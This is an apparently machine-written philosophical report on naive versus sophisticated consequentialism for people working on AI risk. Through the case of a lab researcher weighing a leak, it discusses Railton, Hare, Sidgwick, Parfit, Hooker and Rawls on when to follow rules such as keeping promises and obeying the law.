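# Naive and Sophisticated Consequentialism as Guidance for People Working on AI Risk

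## What naive and sophisticated consequentialism mean, and why AI risk raises the question

Consequentialism is the view that an act is right if and only if no available alternative has better consequences. Naive and sophisticated consequentialism are two ways of applying that view. A naive consequentialist chooses each act by her own estimate of its consequences, usually the direct and visible ones. A sophisticated consequentialist adopts whatever motives, rules and habits lead her to act best by consequentialist standards, even if following them means not calculating consequences in the moment.

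Philosophers have long discussed the difference between naive and sophisticated consequentialism, and it now matters in practice to people working to prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI). Some of them decide each hard case by estimating the consequences. Others follow firm rules, such as keeping promises, obeying the law and taking no drastic step alone. Many of the rule-followers also appeal to consequences, since they think people who follow such rules do more to lower the risk. The two groups can have the same goal and disagree only about method, and which method works better is partly a question of fact.

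### The standard and the method

Consequentialists differ over which consequences are good. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists spreading happiness, creating freedom and promoting the survival of our species as possible goals. The best-known version is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill, who judged consequences by pleasure and pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism*, classic utilitarians gave no direct weight to the past, so if breaking a promise is wrong, it is wrong because of its later effects on people, not simply because someone made the promise.

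Most consequentialists offer their theory as a criterion of rightness, which is what makes an act right, and not as a decision procedure, which is the method a person uses to choose. This is their reply to the objection that nobody could follow the theory, since nobody can trace every effect of every act on everyone for all time. Total return is what makes an investment good, yet an investor who wants the highest return may do best to buy an index fund and stop judging individual shares. Likewise, someone who makes serious mistakes when estimating consequences may bring about better ones if she stops estimating. Bentham, Mill and Henry Sidgwick all wrote that people need not consciously apply the principle of utility each time they act.

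Critics object that a moral standard is useless if nobody consults it. Defenders usually reply that people can still consult it at a higher level, when they choose a decision procedure or repair one that has gone wrong. Two-level theories build on this idea, while the naive view leaves out the higher level. *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* describes the naive view as the "simplest and most obvious version" of the theory, in which one test serves as both the criterion of rightness and the everyday decision procedure.

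Philosophers also disagree about whether actual or expected consequences determine if an act is right. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home, and the bus crashes. Her act was wrong if judged by what happened, but right if judged by what she could reasonably foresee. People working on AI risk have to rely on expected consequences, because an act that slightly lowers the chance of a disaster will usually make no visible difference. They calculate expected consequences by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

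### Two meanings of "sophisticated"

Writers use the word "sophisticated" in two senses, and the EA Forum's *Naive vs. sophisticated consequentialism* records both. (The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.)

In the indirect-effects sense, a sophisticated consequentialist counts effects that are distant, delayed or hard to see. Breaking a commonsense moral rule may look good if one considers only the immediate effects, but it may also lower trust in society, particularly trust in the rule-breaker's own group. Someone who counts those losses will break rules less often, though she still decides case by case by calculating the consequences.

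In the motives sense, a sophisticated consequentialist asks which motives would lead her to act as consequentialism requires, and tries to acquire them. The EA Forum entry originally defined "naive" and "sophisticated" consequentialism in terms of indirect effects. After a reader objected that the entry confused consequentialism with a decision procedure, editors put the motives sense first and moved indirect effects into a note on terminology. Below, "sophisticated" has the motives sense unless stated otherwise.

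The motives sense comes from the philosopher Peter Railton. His *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) distinguishes subjective from objective consequentialism. Under subjective consequentialism, a person facing any choice should try to work out which act would do the most good and then do it. Under objective consequentialism, the right act is the one that would in fact do the most good. Railton's sophisticated consequentialist has a standing commitment to living an objectively consequentialist life and no special attachment to any way of deciding.

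Railton's example is Juan, who looks after his wife because he loves her. A friend asks about all the needier people Juan could be helping. Juan answers that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that people who try to save the world single-handedly burn out. He does not go through this argument each time he does something for her. But he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible, and that readiness to change makes him a consequentialist.

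Railton acknowledges that such habits sometimes lead people to act wrongly. A person who trains herself to help at once in emergencies will occasionally do harm that a moment's thought would have prevented. The habit can still be the right one to have, because without it she would act rightly in emergencies less often, and nobody can train a habit that operates only when speed is best. Railton considers the harmful rescue wrong, even though it came from the best available disposition.

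The two senses differ most clearly when nobody would ever find out what a person did. Suppose that someone could break a promise in complete secrecy. Breaking it would not damage trust, so a person who is sophisticated only in the indirect-effects sense would lose her main reason for keeping her word, while someone who has made herself into a person who keeps promises would still keep it. *The Alienation Objection* also distinguishes a utilitarian who follows a helpful rule as a mere strategy, with her ultimate aims unchanged, from Railton's character, who may come to want other things for their own sake.

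Whether rules work better than calculation is still open. Railton calls the choice among methods "an empirical question (though not an easy one)", and a sophisticated consequentialist who learned that careful calculation worked best in some field would calculate there. "Naive" therefore describes a practice that might turn out to be the better one.

### Why AI risk sharpens the question

AI risk raises the question most obviously because the stakes are so high. Mikita Balesni, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10% in a post that the blogger Zvi reprints in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*. With about 8 billion people alive, an act that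 cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation. The ordinary harm of a broken promise is tiny by comparison. Whether such stakes ever justify crossing a bright line is disputed, but the arithmetic alone explains why the question arises here more than in most jobs.

But nobody can check these probabilities. Balesni and Amodei estimated the probabilities of different events, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to test either figure against. The effect of one employee's act on the total is even harder to estimate.

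People also have few chances to learn from error. Railton describes a man who tries to become happy by watching the people who seem happiest and copying their habits. Nobody can study people who averted extinction by AI and copy them, and if a mistake causes extinction, no one is left to correct the method. The calculator therefore cannot calibrate her estimates. The rule-keeper is almost as badly off, since she chose her rules for their results and cannot observe the result that matters most.

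The people making the estimates also stand to gain from certain answers. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, published in November 2026, describes staff who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protecting its technology. Both OpenAI and Anthropic are planning share offerings that would place them among the most valuable companies in the world. If an executive concludes that the world is safer when his company leads, acting on that conclusion also brings him wealth and power.

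Financial pressure can work against cautious people too. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo had refused to make a promise that he might later have had good reason to break.

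### The choices at issue

Somebody who takes AI risk seriously may first have to decide whether to join or found a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. The argument for doing so is that careful people should be at the frontier, and the argument against is that another strong lab makes everyone hurry. Inside a lab, the same reasoning applies to whether to build faster so that a less careful rival does not get there first. In 2026 Jasmine Wang of OpenAI wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. She guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of frontier-lab employees.

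A company may also want to revise a public pledge because it now believes that keeping it would only hand the lead to others. Individual employees face their hardest choices over information. They can break a confidentiality promise by showing internal information to an outside expert or leaking it to the press. The most extreme option is sabotage, secretly damaging a project they believe to be dangerous.

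The questions about information became concrete in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI fired Wang, Balesni and their colleague Tomek Korbak. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the company suspected them of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. All three deny ever sharing confidential information outside the company. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that OpenAI stood by its decision on 9 October and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies. Neither side has published evidence that would let an outsider decide who is right.

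The researchers dispute that the policies were clear. Korbak, Wang and Balesni (2026) wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that OpenAI was still developing its rules while they worked with outside investigators, and that their former colleagues must now guess what is allowed. The rule "keep your promises" gives firm guidance only to people who know what they have promised.

### A researcher and a leak

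This report uses an invented case as its running example. A researcher at a frontier lab has promised to keep its technical plans confidential. She comes to believe that the plans are dangerous and that leaking them would cut the chance of a catastrophe killing 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000. That is 80,000 lives in expectation (8 billion ÷ 100,000).

A naive consequentialist in her place asks whether the leak would do more good than harm. She weighs the 80,000 lives against her career, a possible lawsuit and the damage to her employer, and concludes that she should leak. She would reach the same conclusion even if she had overstated the benefit a hundredfold, because the leak would still save 800 lives in expectation.

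She ought to ask where the 1 in 100,000 came from. She might have multiplied three guesses: a 10% chance of catastrophe, a 1% chance that the leak prompts a serious government response, and a 1% relative cut in the risk if it does. If each guess could be three times too high or too low, the product could be off by a factor of 27 either way. The true figure could then be anywhere from about 3,000 to 2.2 million lives, and even the low end favours the leak.

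Whether a leak would help or harm is less certain than how large its effect would be. It might teach rivals a dangerous technique or lead labs to shut out independent evaluators. Korbak and colleagues, who were working on limits that several companies would share, say that a story on the news site The Information about OpenAI's supposed new and less transparent model designs undermined their work. If the researcher thinks it 60% likely that her leak lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000 and 40% likely that it raises the risk by the same amount, the expected gain falls to 0.6 × 80,000 − 0.4 × 80,000 = 16,000 lives. A consequentialist who is sophisticated in the indirect-effects sense would make this calculation and still leak, but at even odds she would have no reason to.

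She has also compared the leak only with silence, but consequentialism by definition requires comparing it with every available alternative. Wiblin urges lab employees to object loudly inside the company, and sometimes to quit and speak in public. If an internal objection would achieve part of the same reduction, only the rest counts in favor of the leak.

A sophisticated consequentialist asks instead how she should be disposed to treat confidences, given that she may often feel sure that breaking one would help. To answer, she needs to know how often people who felt this sure were right. She also needs to consider what labs would tell their safety staff, and whether they would admit outside evaluators at all, if they expected such people to leak whenever their own calculations favoured it. She may decide on strict confidentiality, or on confidentiality with an exception defined in advance,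 such as for imminent danger after she has tried every internal route. She may even conclude that people in her position should leak more readily than they do.

If she settles on strict confidentiality, she accepts, like the trained rescuer, that her disposition will sometimes lead her to the worse act. This may be one of those times. If her estimate is correct, the expected result of her silence is 80,000 more deaths.

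## Philosophical arguments for not calculating case by case

A researcher who keeps quiet although she believes a leak would save 80,000 lives in expectation needs a strong argument for her silence. Consequentialist philosophers have worked on that argument since the 1870s. They agree that people who try to work out the best act every time will often do worse than people with good habits, but they disagree about when a person may set a habit aside and whether she should admit doing so.

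### Exceptions to useful rules

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Sidgwick assumed that people are generally happier when they tell the truth, keep promises and obey the law. He also assumed that commonsense morality had adapted to human circumstances, so that its rules roughly match those a utilitarian would choose. He thought the dispute was over exceptions to those rules.

Some exceptions rest on reasons that hold for anyone in the same position. His example is a voter who lies when asked how he voted in a secret ballot. Lying is normally harmful because it misleads the listener and weakens trust in what people say. Here misleading the questioner is useful, and if people come to distrust all such answers, the ballot becomes more secret. Any other voter could give the same reasons, so the liar has in effect replaced a short rule with a longer one, and he should be glad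 if everybody adopted it.

Other exceptions seem harmless only because they are rare. A bridge that would collapse under an army can hold a single traveller, and a person might likewise think that her one lie does no harm because nearly everyone else is honest. Sidgwick could not show that this reasoning is always unsound, but he thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure enough that her example would not weaken other people's honesty. In a community made up only of enlightened utilitarians the reasoning would fail, since each would know that the others in her position were reasoning the same way.

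Frontier labs probably resemble that community more than Victorian England did. Many of their safety staff are likely to know the same arguments about extinction and expected value. Jasmine Wang's guess about what share of lab employees signed the petition implies that the labs employ roughly 14,000 to 17,000 people. If the researcher thinks one leak will not stop labs from trusting their safety staff, she should expect some of those thousands to think the same, so she has to consider the combined effect of all their leaks.

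She could still defend an exception like the voter's, such as one for imminent danger when every internal route has failed. But then she must want everyone who meets those conditions to act on it, including colleagues whose judgement she distrusts. Sidgwick also warns that professions that relax a common moral rule for their own members have mostly done so for the convenience of individuals and not for the good of the community.

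### When to follow rules and when to think

In *Moral Conflicts*, a lecture that came before his book *Moral Thinking*, Hare (1978) asked what kind of reasoning could settle such questions. He imagined two characters, the archangel and the prole. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In any new situation he sees at once what would follow from each option and chooses the one he could accept whichever person's place he had to occupy, so he doesn't need rules. The prole, named after the underclass in George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think in this way at all and has to take his principles from other people. Real people are partly archangel and partly prole.

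Hare calls the archangel's method critical thinking and the prole's intuitive thinking. He argues that critical thinking leads to the same judgements an act-utilitarian would make, because someone who must accept a judgement from every party's position will accept only the one that does best for all of them taken together. Intuitive thinking relies on simple, general principles, because people cannot learn very complicated ones and a principle that fits one situation exactly is useless in the next. A person without such principles would be like a driver who must decide from scratch, at each moment, what to do with the steering wheel and the brake.

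Ingrained principles also protect people from their own self-serving reasoning. Hare says that people under stress can easily "cook" their critical thinking, for instance by persuading themselves that a lie that gets them out of trouble does a lot of good and little harm. The best principles to instil are therefore those that lead people to act most like archangels.

Choosing moral principles takes calculation, but over a whole class of cases. In Hare's example, a seat belt reduces the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increases it in the other 5%. A driver who wants to avoid injury should wear one, and it is a mistake to reject that rule because an unbelted driver would have been thrown clear of a burning car. Hare thinks philosophers make the same mistake when they reject a moral principle because of a bizarre example. One has to weight how good or bad the effects are in each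 kind of case by how often such cases occur.

Nobody has statistics on leaks like the ones Hare had in mind for seat belts, and the answer changes with the guesses. Suppose that 95 of every 100 researchers who feel sure a leak would help are wrong, and that a good leak saves 80,000 lives in expectation. If a bad leak does as much harm as a good one does good, the hundred leaks cause a net loss of 90 × 80,000 = 7.2 million lives in expectation, and a strict rule against leaking is far better. If a bad leak causes only 4,000 deaths, the 95 bad leaks cause 380,000 and the five good ones save 400,000 lives, so leaking is slightly better even though nearly all the leakers were mistaken.

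*Two-level utilitarianism*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists occasions on which Hare thought people should move from rules to critical thinking. One is when principles conflict. In an example from his lecture, Hare has promised his children a picnic on the river when an old friend arrives from Australia with only one afternoon to see the Oxford colleges. He may decide to break the promise, though he ought to feel a twinge about it. Hare also thought people should think critically when a case is so unusual that they doubt their principles fit it, and when they are choosing their principles in the first place.

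Hare gives no further rule for when to calculate. "There is no philosophical answer to the question", he says, because it depends on each person's powers of thought and character. Those who trust themselves too far risk becoming what he calls fallen archangels. But a person has to judge her own reliability with the same judgement that is in doubt. Someone who rationalises a lie can also overestimate her own honesty, so the advice is least useful to the overconfident, who need it most.

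### Holding firmly to a rule one believes is only useful

A rule that is meant to protect people from motivated reasoning has to hold even when the reasoning looks good. Critics doubt that anyone can hold a rule that firmly while seeing it as a tool. Kris Yotam's wiki records the objection that two-level theory weakens people's commitment to their own principles. A religious believer may keep a rule because she takes it to be God's will, whereas a follower of Hare knows that her rule is an approximation.

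Hare relies on feeling to close this gap. He imagines himself at the Berlin Wall, hiding a young woman in his baggage because the East German police would interrogate her about her father, who has escaped. He is certain that he ought to lie to the guards, but he feels guilty when he does, and he thinks he would be a worse man without the guilt. For the same reason, he dislikes calling moral principles "rules of thumb", since an engineer feels no compunction about departing from a rule of thumb. But guilt only makes people more reluctant to break a rule, and a sufficiently confident person will still break it, as Hare does in his example.

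Railton gives an example of a commitment that holds even when breaking it would do more good. Juan and his wife, Linda, live apart and normally meet every other week. One week she seems depressed, so Juan decides to make an extra trip. The fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to help dig a well in a drought-stricken village, even after counting Linda's low spirits and his own guilt. Juan knows this and goes anyway. Railton says that Juan acts wrongly. But he argues that a Juan who could have stayed at home and written the cheque would have been less devoted to Linda, perhaps more cynical and self-centred, and might have done less good over his whole life. Sidgwick had held that a utilitarian always does wrong if she knowingly does less good than she could. Railton thinks Sidgwick confused the question of which act is best with the question of which character is best.

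A person can also take something up for its results and come to value it for its own sake. Railton's example is a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. A coach advises him to think about the play itself, and he learns to love it and plays better. He would have dropped the experiment if his game had not improved. He is not deceiving himself, since he knows throughout that he also wants to win. Railton gives "a qualified yes" to the question of whether people can reshape their lives this way.

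Against Railton, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that even a consequentialist who acts out of pure affection is disposed to keep a friendship only as long as it passes a consequentialist test. On their view, the conditions that govern a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is. Their objection can be extended to promises. An employer gets little assurance from a researcher who says she will keep a confidence until she concludes that keeping confidences does more harm than good.

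Almost all commitments have conditions, though. Most people would break a lunch appointment to save a life, and their friends would not call their promises worthless. Railton points out that a man can be truly committed to both his wife and his child, even though he cannot put both first when their needs conflict. So a conditional promise can be firm if the condition is hard to meet and somebody other than the promiser can tell when it has been met. A promise that depends on the researcher's own estimate of the risk fails the second requirement, because other people cannot tell when the condition has been met.

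Her promise also lacks the emotional support that Juan's devotion has. Juan loves Linda, and the tennis player enjoys tennis, but few people have feelings like these about a confidentiality agreement. She might instead care about being someone who keeps her word, or about the colleagues a leak would hurt. How long those feelings would last once she thought about 80,000 deaths is a psychological question, and the philosophers address it only through imagined cases.

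### Good motives that lead to wrong acts

Parfit (1984) explains in *Reasons and Persons* why a consequentialist can consistently recommend motives that lead people to do less good than they could. He calls a moral theory indirectly collectively self-defeating if its aims are worse achieved when several people try to achieve them, and he believes this is probably true of consequentialism. He imagines a world of "pure do-gooders", who are always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best. They would seldom act on love for particular people or on the desire to do their own work well, which are among the main sources of happiness. The world might therefore be worse than it could be, even if each of them always chose the best act available.

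Pure do-gooders would also deceive themselves. Parfit remarks that if we want somebody dead, we find it easy to believe falsely that the death would be for the best. It would therefore be better if people were strongly disposed not to kill, even when they think killing would do good. In his view, none of this refutes consequentialism, because consequentialism itself implies that people should not make themselves pure do-gooders.

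Parfit says that he assumes the facts here without trying to establish them. He also notes that pure do-gooders are rare, so they may do no harm on the whole. When most people do little for strangers, a few people who live entirely for doing good may improve the outcome. Therefore, the argument that the world would go badly if everyone calculated case by case does not show that one researcher at a frontier lab should not do so.

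The disposition Parfit recommends also gives little protection when the estimated benefits are very large. He says it should give way when the agent believes that killing would make the outcome very much better, and he makes similar but weaker claims about deception. A person with that disposition would resist lying for a small gain, but she would probably leak if she believed her own estimate of 80,000 lives.

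Parfit argues that a person who acts wrongly out of a good disposition may not be to blame. In his example, Clare gives her child some benefit when she could have given a stranger much greater ones. As a consequentialist, she thinks this is wrong. But she thinks it would also be wrong to make herself stop loving her child, so she regards the act as "blameless wrongdoing".

Parfit then considers a case in which Clare saves her child's life and several strangers die as a result. Here she might no longer be able to make the same claim, since the world might have gone better if she had not loved her child. She could reply that she had no reason to expect her love to have such an effect. The silent researcher's case is much closer to this second one, and the same reply is weaker coming from her. Somebody who joins a lab because she fears that AI could kill everyone can foresee that a duty of confidentiality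 may one day keep her from giving a warning.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has turned these separate judgements of acts and motives into a general theory. *Consequentialism and decision procedures* (Ord 2005) starts from the standard reply that consequentialism does not oblige anyone to calculate. Ord thinks this reply has deep practical implications and that a consequentialist should perhaps give up calculation altogether. Global consequentialism, which he discusses in *How To Be a Consequentialist About Everything* (2008), judges everything by its consequences, including acts, rules and motives. His doctoral thesis, *Beyond action* (2009), applies the idea to decision making, motivation and character.

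Global consequentialism gives the researcher several answers. Loyalty to her word may be the best motive, a strict rule may be the best way to decide, and leaking may be the best act. These answers do not contradict one another, because each is about a different thing. But she has one decision to make, and if she asks only which act would be right today, she gets the same answer an act consequentialist would give. The judgements about motives and procedures are most useful to her earlier, while she is still forming her habits.

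A self-effacing theory goes further, since by its own standard people should not believe it. Railton imagines an all-knowing demon who punishes humanity to the extent that people do not follow Kant's ethics. Consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, and perhaps even to erase consequentialism from human memory. He does not think this would make consequentialism false, because whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether it is good for people to accept it.

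A weak version of the demon case could arise in AI policy. If companies and governments listened only to people who keep promises for their own sake, someone who wanted to reduce AI risk would have reason to become such a person. If she fully succeeded, though, she would no longer notice when the rules had stopped working. Hare argues more generally that not everybody can be a prole all the time, because somebody has to choose the principles.

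### Keeping the theory secret

If most people do best with simple rules and a few can tell when to break them, the few have a reason to hide what they are doing. Sidgwick accepted this, writing that it may be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. He thought the belief that secrecy can make an act right should itself stay comparatively secret. He added that a utilitarian might even hope that ordinary people will reject his theory, since its complicated calculations would probably lead them to bad results.

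He admitted that these conclusions were paradoxical and gave utilitarian reasons for the ordinary view that secrecy does not make a bad act good. Social disapproval can restrain only acts that people hear about, and concealment damages the habit of telling the truth.

The philosopher Bernard Williams condemned the doctrine as "Government House utilitarianism". The name, which refers to a colonial governor's residence, suggests a ruling class that keeps the true principles to itself and teaches its subjects simpler ones. The objection is about power as well as honesty, and it applies readily to a small group inside powerful companies who believe they understand a danger better than the public does.

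Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defend Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010). They accept that consequentialism seems to imply that it is sometimes right to do in secret what one could not rightly do in public or advocate publicly. Accepting this, they argue, makes it possible to explain why consequentialism deserves acceptance even if people disapprove of some of its implications. Brad Hooker, a rule consequentialist, replied in *Publicity in morality* that act consequentialists also judge blaming, punishing and recommending by their consequences, so on their view it can be right to do something that one should not recommend even in private. But he notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer see strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances.

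John Rawls and others rule out secret moralities from the start by requiring that people can always teach a true moral theory publicly without violating it. Railton replies that this condition begs the question, because it exempts one kind of act, teaching a theory, from being judged by its consequences.

The defenders make a good case that secret exceptions are consistent with consequentialism, but accepting them may be unwise for people who work on AI risk. If an advocate accepts secret exceptions in principle, a listener learns very little from her public promise to follow the rules, because she would make the same promise if she planned to break it. The listener may well know this, since Sidgwick and his defenders published their arguments for secrecy. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's concession about most circumstances does not remove the worry, because an advocate might think that the exception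 applies when everyone alive is under threat. Anyone who wants governments and companies to rely on her word therefore has a consequentialist reason to sincerely reject secret exceptions.

### The researcher at Hare's two levels

The researcher begins at the intuitive level, with the principle that one should keep confidences. But she also believes that one should warn people who are in danger, and here the two principles conflict. Her case is also highly unusual, because people learned to keep confidences by dealing with private matters and trade secrets, not with technical plans that might contribute to human extinction. So by Hare's account she should think critically. Lack of time is no excuse, since she may have weeks to think.

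At the critical level she has to find a judgement that she could accept from the position of her colleagues, her employer and 8 billion other people. Unlike an archangel, who would know whether the leak would help, she can only guess that it is somewhat more likely to help than to harm. If she became modestly less confident, she would no longer have a reason to leak. Hare's theory therefore gives her no stable answer. Simple principles suit a person who knows as little as she does, but hers conflict, and she would need an archangel's knowledge to settle the conflict.

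She could use critical thinking to choose a general principle about leaks, but nobody has the figures she would need. Hare would also let her take her principles from people whose critical thinking she trusts. That advice is useful before she signs the agreement, but afterwards she may not be able to describe her problem to an outsider she trusts without breaking the confidence she is asking about.

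Self-serving reasoning can favor silence as well as disclosure, so the danger of it does not settle the matter in favor of silence. In Hare's example, a person lies to get himself out of trouble, so self-interest favors breaking the rule. At a frontier lab, self-interest also gives a researcher reason to keep the rule, because silence protects her salary, her friendships and sometimes a fortune in shares. A researcher who finds the case for confidentiality convincing should be as suspicious of her reasoning as one who longs to be the person who raised the alarm.

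Sidgwick's remarks on rebellion suggest how a leaker and the employer who dismisses her could both be justified. People commonly think that rebellion is sometimes necessary, but that governments should always resist it and punish the leaders of failed revolts severely, because otherwise people would rebel without sufficient cause. On the same reasoning, a lab might be right to dismiss every leaker, including one who was right to leak. The prospect of dismissal would deter people with weak grounds, but it would also deter people with good grounds who have children to support, and it would not deter fanatics.

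Railton offers a way to make the dilemma rarer. He says that people everywhere may have to drop what they are doing and help when there is no organised disaster relief, but that untrained volunteers mostly get in the way when a good system exists. Similarly, the researcher would have much less reason to go to the press if a competent outside body could receive her evidence in confidence and act on it. She could do more good by helping to set up such a body than by leaking. If none exists when she sees the plans, she still has to decide how far to trust her own estimate.

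## Rule consequentialism, promises and the law

Railton and Hare think breaking a useful rule is right whenever it would do more good. Rule consequentialists, by contrast, think an act is wrong if the best code of rules forbids it, even when it would do more good than obeying. Brad Hooker's *Rule Consequentialism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003) names George Berkeley as arguably the first to hold this view. Berkeley wrote in 1712 that people should frame moral rules for the good of mankind, but that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule".

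A researcher who accepts rule consequentialism and is considering a leak asks which rule about confidential information would do the most good if nearly everybody accepted it. She does not decide by asking whether her own leak would help, or which habits would suit her character.

### The ideal code

Hooker (2000) defends rule consequentialism in *Ideal Code, Real World*. He holds that an act is wrong if and only if it breaks the code that would have the greatest expected value if "the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation" accepted it.

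Hooker takes 90% as a reasonable figure for the overwhelming majority. He doesn't use 100% because a code written for a world in which everyone accepted it would have no rules about punishment, since there would be hardly anyone to punish and every extra rule takes effort to teach. He admits that 90% is somewhat arbitrary and that 89% would do as well. He refers to new generations so that the difficulty of persuading people who already believe in a bad rule doesn't count in its favor.

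The code also has to be easy enough to learn. Suppose a simple code is worth n once people have accepted it, and a more demanding one is worth n + 5. If teaching the simple code reduces that value by 1 and teaching the demanding one reduces it by 7, the simple code is better, at n − 1 against n − 2. When two codes tie, Hooker prefers the one closer to conventional morality, because social changes often have unexpected bad effects.

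He thinks the winning code would forbid attacking innocent people, stealing, lying and breaking promises. It would also require people to prevent disasters, even if that meant breaking other rules.

### Promises and the right to recalculate

The argument for a strict rule about promises starts from their purpose. In *Two Concepts of Rules*, Rawls (1955) says that people who promise "abdicate" their right to decide later on the merits, so that others can make plans around them. He compares promising to baseball. A batter may argue that the game would be better with four strikes, but if he asks for a fourth strike today because it would be best on the whole, he has misunderstood the game. Rawls thinks the same of someone whose only excuse for breaking a promise is that breaking it was best on the whole. Consequences can justify the practice of promising, but the practice does not let each promiser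 appeal to them.

Rawls first used this distinction to answer E. F. Carritt's objection that a utilitarian would have to hang an innocent man if doing so would stop a crime wave. Rawls asks who would have the authority to do it. He imagines an institution, "telishment," under which officials may frame an innocent person whenever they think it would serve society. Nobody could check the officials, and nobody would know whether a convict was guilty. Almost nobody could defend such an institution, even if a single secret hanging might look useful. The researcher can test her exception in the same way. If a confidentiality agreement openly let each employee disclose whatever she sincerely believed the world should know, no lab would show its plans to someone on those terms.

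Hare worried that people calculate badly, but in *Consequences of Utilitarianism* (1967), D. H. Hodgson claimed that act-utilitarians would do worse than rule-followers even if they never made a mistake. MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics Handout 15* sets out his argument. Perfect act-utilitarians tell the truth only when it has the best consequences, and it has those consequences only if the listener expects the truth. But the listener has no reason to expect it unless he thinks the speaker expects to be believed. Suppose two people in separate rooms must press the same one of two buttons for any good to come of it, and one sends the other a message saying that she pressed red. She should tell the truth if he will believe her and lie if he will assume the opposite, but neither of them has any reason to settle on one or the other. Promises fail for the same reason, so perfect act-utilitarians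 can neither share information nor make plans.

According to PhilArchive's summary, David Lewis replied in *Utilitarianism and Truthfulness* (1972) that Hodgson had tacitly assumed his utilitarians knew only what the example stipulated. Real people would also know, for instance, that speakers of their language usually tell the truth, and that could break the deadlock. Adrian Piper objects in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* that such expectations presuppose the practice that Hodgson doubts a society of utilitarians could establish. Lewis also wrote that consequentialism is "all wrong as everyday ethics", as Daniel Nolan notes in *What Would Lewis Do?*, so he was not defending utilitarianism as a way of life.

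Lewis's reply is convincing for people who work on AI, because they live among others who mostly tell the truth. It is less reassuring about promises, because a promise has to hold after circumstances change. Peter Singer suggested that a utilitarian's promise could work as a prediction. The utilitarian expects to do the act because she now thinks it will be best, counting the harm of disappointing the listener. The MIT handout answers that such a prediction is worth less than a promise because the speaker may change her mind. If two labs agree to put off a dangerous training run for a year, each needs to know that the other will still be waiting in the tenth month, when its forecasts may look quite different. Formal models of commitment can quantify that loss of assurance.

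### Obeying the law

Laws also let people rely on one another, and even people with no selfish motives need them. Smart (1956), in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism*, imagined a country of utilitarians without traffic rules. Four drivers with urgent appointments reach a crossroads at once. The best result is for one to go and three to stop, but no driver can be sure that the others will stop, so all four play safe and everyone is late. A traffic light would solve the problem by showing each driver what the others will do. Laws in general give people some knowledge of how others are likely to act. According to *Utilitarianism, Institutions, and Justice*, the principle of utility gives a person no useful guidance without some such knowledge.

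A law on AI safety would work the same way. If every company obeyed a testing requirement because it was the law, a company that delayed a release to run the tests would know that its rivals were delaying too. If each company obeyed only when it expected obeying to have better results, none could count on the others, and careful companies would have less reason to wait.

Smart, an act-utilitarian, thought the rule of the road matters only as evidence of what other drivers will do. In a country of "super-anarchists" who always did the opposite of what they were told, the sensible driver would break the rule too. So Smart saw a case for breaking a law when nobody's expectations depend on it. His example was a man who, during a drought, secretly waters a hidden flower bed and sends the flowers to a home for old ladies. He saw a reason against it too, since the man would find it harder to urge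 others to obey. Like Sidgwick, he also thought the excuse would fail in a society where everyone reasoned this way, so nobody there should water. A rule consequentialist would also conclude that nobody should water, but without asking how her neighbours reason.

The argument supports a strong presumption in favour of obeying the law, but it doesn't require obedience to every law. A code that required people to carry out laws ordering persecution would do terrible harm in some countries, and an exception for such laws is easy to teach. Laws also bind people who never agreed to them, so they lack some of the force of a promise.

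### Rule worship and collapse

Smart's best-known charge against rule consequentialism is "superstitious rule-worship". Suppose following a rule gives the best result 99% of the time, and a person has worked out, correctly and impartially, that today is an exception. If she still follows the rule, she lets avoidable misery happen. Smart compares her to a sailor whose almanac gives the right position 99% of the time. If the sailor finds through a long and perfectly reliable calculation that the almanac is wrong, it would be absurd for him to steer by it anyway.

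Smart grants that the sailor might stick to the almanac if he were likely to make a mistake. Even a skilled calculator can have reason to do so. Suppose the almanac is right 99% of the time and the sailor's own calculation 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and there are only two possible answers. When the two disagree, the almanac is right about 84% of the time (0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0495, against 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095). The researcher's estimate is surely much less reliable than the sailor's, but she also doesn't know how reliable her almanac is.

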